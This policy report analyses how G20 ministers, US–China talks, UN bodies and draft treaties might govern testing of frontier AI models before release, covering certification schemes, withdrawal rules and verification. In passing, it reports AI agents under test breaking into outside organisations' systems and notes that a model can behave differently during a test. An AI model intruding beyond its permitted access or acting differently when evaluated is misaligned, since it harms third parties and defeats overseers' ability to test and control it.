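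Their committee would coordinate policies across sectors, draft technical standards and help poorer countries pay to implement them. It would include governments and experts from outside the G20, with a dedicated working group for the Global South. This addresses a weakness of the finance model, in which a small group of rich countries wrote the rules for decades before others could take part. But Ahmed and colleagues don't propose limits on AI capabilities or penalties for exceeding them, and they list a "limited ability to enforce policies across member states" among the G20's drawbacks.

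*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" explicitly modelled on the FSB. Supported by national regulators and standard-setting bodies, the board would work to prevent AI-related crises or stop them spreading. It would also deal directly with technology companies, which makes sense when they know more about the newest models than any government does.

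The trouble with both proposals is that the FSB coordinates standard-setters that had existed for years before it, and those rely on national supervisors with inspectors, lawyers and the power to close a bank. A board for AI would have much less to coordinate. The G20 could create one quickly, but the board might spend its first five years doing what the Basel Committee did in the 1970s and 1980s, when it took 14 years to produce its first capital standard.

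Supporters can reply that the order matters less than it seems. The FSB's charter lets it develop standards itself where no other body covers the subject, and an AI board could have the same power from the start. G20 leaders could give it a deadline, as they gave the drafters of Basel III, and require it to report back at each summit. Officials who have to explain every year why a standard isn't ready are more likely to finish it. This seems right, provided that the leaders ask for something specific, such as a common procedure by the end of next year for testing whether models can help with biological weapons, rather than telling the board to "promote responsible AI".

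### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a more forceful design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which states would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. Members would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each state would pass the necessary laws and appoint a regulator, and the organisation would check whether these arrangements met the standards. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions, and certification could require a state to apply both bans.

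Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. American aviation officials already do something similar on their own, assessing each country's regulator and leaving it to inspect the planes. If they judge that a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, its airlines can't add new flights to the United States.

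This has two advantages for AI. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a developer's laboratory or see its trade secrets, which several governments would probably refuse to allow. A country that stayed out would also lose trade, much as a low-tax country that stays out of the minimum tax can lose revenue. The Basel Committee's peer reviews have never carried such a penalty, and the EU could accept its poor grade in 2014.

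Import bans would be hard to apply, however. If a factory uses an AI model to plan its production, every product it ships has AI in its supply chain, and customs officers can't detect that by inspecting the product. As more firms use AI, a strict ban would eventually cover almost everything an uncertified country exports. That country would probably also challenge the ban under trade law. A narrower ban could start with the models themselves, by denying uncertified developers access to members' customers and data centres. That would be easier to enforce, but it would do little about models whose weights anyone can download.

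A certifier could also be too lenient, because governments would be judging one another and those expecting to be judged next would have a reason to go easy. The banking reviewers gave the EU a bad mark, which suggests that leniency isn't inevitable. But they had a precise text to compare the EU's rules with. Without an agreed procedure for testing AI, a certificate might only confirm that a country has passed a law and set up an office.

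Speed is also a worry, because developers replace their leading models within months. Basel III took 20 months from the London summit to a finished text and about three more years to reach EU law. The minimum tax took more than ten years from the action plan to the first tax bills. But most of that time went on negotiating duties and passing laws, which governments would only have to do once if a technical body could then update the tests. They could also begin with the few countries that host frontier developers, since a standard covering those countries would reach most frontier models.

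That makes the United States harder to bypass than it was in tax, where other countries could still collect from American subsidiaries in their territory. A certification scheme could offer the United States the same bargain as the minimum tax did, by accepting American rules as equivalent to its own. But in tax, other countries could recognise an existing federal system. No federal law requires frontier developers to test their models, so a certification scheme would currently have no federal testing rules to accept.

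## What G20 governments will accept, and agreements among fewer states

On 2 September 2026, at a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, under the US presidency, G20 ministers published two non-binding texts on how they want to govern emerging technologies: the Carolina Principles and a longer ministerial statement. Neither text mentions frontier models or asks anyone to evaluate a model before its release. But the wording is milder than much of the press coverage suggested, and a government could pass a testing law at home without contradicting it.

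### The Carolina Principles, clause by clause

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) lists 24 aims in three groups, on research, commercialisation and adoption. Each group opens with "We aim to", so the ministers promised to try. The principles apply to emerging technologies in general and do not mention artificial intelligence by name.

In the preamble, the ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" when they govern emerging technologies, but allow them to take part in international discussions. This is a weaker commitment than G20 leaders made three years earlier, in 2023, when they promised to promote such discussions. The wording doesn't rule out an international testing protocol, because a state that joins a treaty is using its sovereignty, but a government that wants to stay out can now cite it.

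The ministers would rather use the regulators they already have. Their first aim on adoption is to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate", so that a medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and a bank supervisor with AI in lending. This makes sense for applications, since those regulators know what can go wrong in their field. It works less well for a frontier model, which has no sector until somebody uses it. For example, a medicines regulator isn't responsible for testing whether a new chatbot can break into a power company's network.

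The ministers aim to focus any new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Governments could disagree about whether this covers testing frontier models, and the ministers named nobody to settle the question. A government in favor of testing could argue that no sector regulator does it, while one opposed could reply that its laws on computer crime and product liability already apply.

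The ministers also aim to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they evaluate regulatory approaches. For example, if a model would help doctors catch cancers earlier, a three-month wait for test results means three months of later diagnoses. The clause doesn't mention the harm of adopting something dangerous too soon, although the ministers add "among other factors" and refer elsewhere to balancing risks and opportunities.

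The ministers mention testing several times, but as a path to market. They support regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company try out a product under supervision with some rules relaxed, and other realistic tests of whether a technology works and whether people can use it. They also want to consider faster review for pilot projects, on the grounds that "supervised environments carry lower risk". That assumption looks doubtful for frontier models after a summer in which models under test reached outside organisations' systems. These tests also differ in purpose from a testing protocol, which checks whether there is a reason to keep a model off the market.

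The aim on standards would probably be the most useful to anyone drafting such a protocol. The ministers favour "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", including international ones. Such standards set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it. One example would be a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen.

The G20 (2026) ministerial statement discusses AI by name, mostly its use in public services, its effect on jobs and its treatment under intellectual property law. The ministers want to get better at evaluating AI, but only in government pilot projects, for example to judge whether an AI tool in a hospital is worth expanding. They acknowledge the G20 AI Principles, whereas G20 leaders used to reaffirm them.

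The ministers write that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Customers can judge whether a model writes good code but not whether it would help someone build a weapon, and most of the people harmed would not be customers. The same passage encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is the closest the ministers came to frontier testing. The national institutes that evaluate models already do this work.

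### The reported ban on new regulators

Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) both reported that the principles call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Neither the published principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a clause. In the closest passages, ministers prefer existing rules where they fit.

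The claim does match what Washington wanted. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). On the first day, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who was co-hosting, described the principles to reporters without giving them a copy (The Straits Times, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*). The public record doesn't show whether reporters relied on American descriptions or other governments removed the clause from an earlier draft.

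The clause on new rules shows a smaller difference of the same kind. Outlook Business' *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation* quotes Kratsios as saying governments would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". The ministers instead wrote "focus", which is looser because a government can focus on one thing and still do others.

These details matter because, as Stan points out, national governments cite G20 language when they act at home. If the ministers had advised against new regulators, opponents of the EU's AI Office, or of a similar office elsewhere, could have quoted them. The published principles give those opponents much less to quote.

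The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all G20 nations had endorsed the principles, but the United States had excluded South Africa from the year's meetings. The ministers describe themselves more narrowly, as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

### What four governments want

The United States warned the other G20 members at Chapel Hill against requiring approval before AI systems are released. It called such a requirement an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines, and argued that it would delay new products (IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026)).

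President Trump was blunter at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and promising not to allow it (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI. The same day, he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both thought at least minimal safeguards would be positive. When a reporter asked what those might be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz.

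These positions conflict less than they seem to. The administration objects to compulsory approval and to international control over American companies, but not to testing itself, which it arranges with developers by agreement. In June it had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, although there was no testing law. Kratsios had told G7 ministers in December 2025 that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation" (Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*). Washington might therefore accept a shared testing method, as long as no foreign body could use it to stop an American model.

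Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation at the 2025 APEC summit. It could set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). In Shenzhen a year later, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

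But China is suspicious of safety rules from American companies. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, Business Standard reported. The account also criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. Beijing would probably make the same complaint about any protocol that let American officials decide which countries are safe enough to have a model.

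The European Union already had its own AI law, the AI Act, in force when it endorsed the Carolina Principles. It had little reason to block them, because the ministers recognise each member's "respective legal frameworks", which for the EU include the Act. According to InfoCom, the EU's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, used her remarks at Chapel Hill to support more innovation, warn of new threats, citing recent attacks by uncontrolled models, and call for close international coordination.

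India has said less about frontier testing, so this report infers its position from two declarations. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted, called for wider access to AI and relied on voluntary measures (Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026)). On 15 November 2026, India joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, Asianet Newsable reported. India seems to care more about getting computing power and chips than about restricting models that other countries build. Few of the G20's developing members host a frontier developer, so others may well have the same priorities.

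Company leaders gave the ministers conflicting advice. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked them to set up safety tests for AI systems, The Straits Times reported, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. Huang's advice suits products whose faults show up gradually and can be fixed, but under it governments would not regulate the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic until one had happened.

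### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are meanwhile discussing testing with each other. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

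On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This comes closer to the subject of a testing protocol than any G20 text does. But a government can exchange practices without adopting any, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list the exchange.

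The incident channel is still mostly an intention. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses, and Washington could use the channel to explain that no one had ordered it. But neither government has said publicly which incidents call for a warning, who would staff the channel or how the other side should respond. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

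The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November didn't fill these gaps. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chip technology, which probably made agreement harder.

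### The Miami summit

The G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort owned by the president's family (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). Business Standard reported that they will consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. As of early December, the outcome is pending. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but no legal force.

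AI does not seem to be the main dispute over the leaders' declaration. *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (Осколкова, 2026) reports that governments disagree about an American attempt to revise world trade rules in a way that would legitimise US tariffs, and that their envoys planned a last round of talks for 11 and 12 December. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), two delegates said in the summer that the United States wanted to narrow the text to migration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". AI is missing from that list, perhaps because the Americans expected to deal with it through the ministers' texts.

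The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026). This may matter more for testing than anything in the Miami declaration. The UK will write the first draft of the next leaders' text, and it hosted the Bletchley summit, runs one of the leading testing institutes and coordinates the international network of them.

### Does consensus rule out binding tests?

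Many people who follow the G20 would say that it can't produce binding tests because its members would all have to agree. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The G20 adopts a declaration only if no member blocks it.
2. The United States would block a declaration that committed members to binding tests.
3. Without such a declaration, the G20 cannot start a process that leads to binding tests.
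4. Therefore, the G20 cannot lead to binding tests.

An American veto can't be the only obstacle to a G20 commitment on testing frontier AI. In Johannesburg in 2025, the other members adopted a declaration that the United States opposed, and the South African president, Cyril Ramaphosa, claimed "overwhelming consensus" for it, Dawn reported. Even without American negotiators present, they did not mention testing frontier models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, they focused instead on AI as a tool for development and a public good that countries should govern together.

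The second premise is well supported for now, given Trump's speech at APEC and the American warnings at Chapel Hill. But it describes one administration's policy, and the usual reply is that a crisis could change it. That idea had a small test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July and other incidents came to light over the following weeks. G20 ministers met that September and still agreed on principles about speeding up adoption. Governments responded elsewhere, through the US–China dialogue and the voluntary White House Accord. These incidents show only that alarm about AI doesn't automatically change what the G20 agrees to, and a disaster with many deaths could well have a different effect.

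An agreement between the United States and China seems more likely to change what the G20 can accept by consensus. If the two agreed on how to test whether models can help with biological weapons, for example, hardly any other member would have a strong reason to object, since most have no frontier developer to protect. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves, and more than a hundred other states joined afterwards. The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement today, as they haven't even defined what counts as an incident.

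The third premise is the weakest. A G20 text can begin a process without specifying its outcome. The plan on profit shifting that leaders endorsed in 2013 did not include the 15 per cent minimum tax that governments agreed on eight years later. G20 leaders could similarly ask the network of testing institutes to produce a common procedure for measuring a few dangerous capabilities by a set deadline. This would fit the ministers' wording about measurement science, create no new regulator, and let each country decide what to do with the results. It would also mean inviting China and India, since neither belongs to the network. The United States may or may not agree, but it has less reason to block this than to block a duty to test.

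The consensus argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that no G20 declaration will commit governments to binding tests while American policy stays as it is.

### Agreements that need fewer governments

States that want binding tests could write a treaty among themselves without a G20 mandate, and they could settle details that a larger group would leave vague. The obvious candidates are members of the institute network such as the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which already run joint tests. They have few frontier developers between them but many customers, so the treaty would work mainly by controlling who can sell to those customers.

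A framework convention with later protocols, like the one on the ozone layer, is slower but can include more countries, since each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. For frontier AI, a convention could oblige each party to set up an evaluating institute and report serious incidents, and a first protocol could cover tests for biological weapons. The Council of Europe's AI treaty could serve as the convention, but its exemptions for national security and much research would complicate rules for testing before release.

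Market-access conditions need the fewest governments, because any country can decide what companies may sell on its territory. The EU already does this, and a scheme that certified whole jurisdictions would put the same pressure on governments. An American developer would have to meet the conditions or lose the market, even if the US government objected.

Washington would object to a European testing rule, however, and could quote the Chapel Hill statement. In it, the ministers want regulations to "avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to international trade" and promise to look for "unnecessary market access barriers". The EU could answer that the test is necessary, and point out that the same ministers welcomed ways to "minimize duplicative testing". If several countries recognised one another's results, a developer would save money by taking one test instead of ten. That saving might be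 the best argument for getting developers to support a common procedure.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produce a yearly report on what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and others, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

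Neither can make rules. The General Assembly wanted reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel can explain that a danger is growing but cannot say that a particular model should stay off the market. The Straits Times reported from the Chapel Hill meeting that a UN panel, apparently this one, had already warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy. The ministers then agreed on texts that do not appear to reflect that warning.

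Unlike the G20, the UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so no single government has a veto, and almost every country takes part. If the UN's scientific panel agreed on, for instance, how to measure a model's help with biological weapons, governments negotiating a treaty elsewhere could adopt that measure without relying on an American or Chinese definition. This would be slow, and frontier developers would still have to share enough information for the panel to make an informed judgment.

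### Six questions for a draft treaty

The most detailed treaty proposals would impose stricter limits than testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans until developers could continue safely. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to be catastrophic. The answers below draw partly on MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

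| Question | Answer in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The United States and China first, with other states joining later |
| Which models trigger it? | Those whose training uses more than a set amount of computing |
| What do the testers test for? | The limits depend on the scale of training, not on test results |
| Who checks? | An Executive Council of members, with tracking of AI chips and their use |
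| Which result bars release? | The limit applies earlier, to training itself |
| What follows a breach? | Legal prohibitions on dangerous research at home; against a state, action by the other parties |

The draft is clear about whom it binds and what triggers it, but it hardly deals with testing because it is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built. An advantage of limiting training is that inspectors can count chips and estimate computing use, whereas a model can behave differently during a test. But a limit would also stop harmless models of the same size, along with whatever good they might do.

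Scher and colleagues think the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They concede that the political will doesn't exist. An agreement that requires the United States and China to halt their own leading developers is much further from current policy than an exchange of testing practices.

A proposal summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* is closer to a testing protocol. The paper reviews treaty ideas published since 2023 and suggests a computing threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, including compulsory model audits. Developers could exceed the threshold if they accepted the audits, so governments that consider a halt extreme might find this easier to discuss.

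### How states would leave or relax an agreement

States are more willing to join a treaty they can leave, but a treaty that is too easy to leave won't constrain them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how to balance the two. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap or let a member withdraw.

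Existing treaties offer little help with the first question. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly contain rules for a state that wants to withdraw before the treaty has achieved its aim.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap against four standards. A condition should track whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to meet it only on paper. It should leave states enough control over their own decisions, it should be clear to everyone when it has been met, and preferably it should have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks the standards in roughly that order, though he notes that a condition that tracks the danger well is usually hard to verify.

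A fixed end date, for example, is easy to verify, but it is not based on the level of danger, and developers could spend the time preparing to advance quickly once the cap expires. A council of safety experts could judge the danger better, but governments might disagree with its judgment and resent being bound by it. Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would stay in place for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it, and a state could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances.

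He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how fast a rival could catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a country outside the treaty got enough chips to match the members' largest permitted training run and started building a data centre, a member bound by a longer notice period could still be waiting to leave when the outsider switched its machines on. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites.

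Most of this would be simpler in a testing treaty. The parties would have no cap to lift, and they could replace an outdated test without ending the agreement. A notice period for withdrawal would still matter, because a government might want to leave just as its leading developer was about to fail a test. If the treaty kept a departing state bound for four months, the developer would have to pass the test, delay its release or break the law during that time. Four months may be long enough for other governments to respond, but it is also long enough for a rival to release a better model.

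### Checking that others comply

Verification is hardest for treaties that try to stop progress altogether. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data, so a lasting halt has to cover all three. If states limited only computing power, researchers could find algorithms that do more with the same chips. Governments can track chips because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Research is much harder to monitor, since a small team could have an important idea without using much computing power.

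Some researchers have proposed building the controls into the hardware. Finke describes a scheme in which each party holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. He hopes for something like this but assumes it won't be available, so cheating would mainly damage a government's reputation. Countries that plan to keep trading with one another have some reason to care about that, but a government that thought it was about to win the race might not.

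The parties to a testing treaty would have less to verify. They would need to know that a large model exists, that the version on sale is the one the evaluators tested, and that the evaluators did the work properly. Chip tracking would help them detect large models. To confirm that the version on sale is the one tested, evaluators could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and check it again after release, if the developer let them. An institute from another country could check the evaluators' work by repeating some of the tests, and the network's joint exercises would be useful for this.

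Even with these measures, better algorithms could produce a dangerous model below the threshold that triggers a test, so the parties would have to keep lowering that threshold. They would also have to give foreign evaluators access to their most valuable models, or find a way for the evaluators to run tests without being able to copy anything. American and Chinese officials would find that very hard to accept, even if they had already agreed on what to test for.
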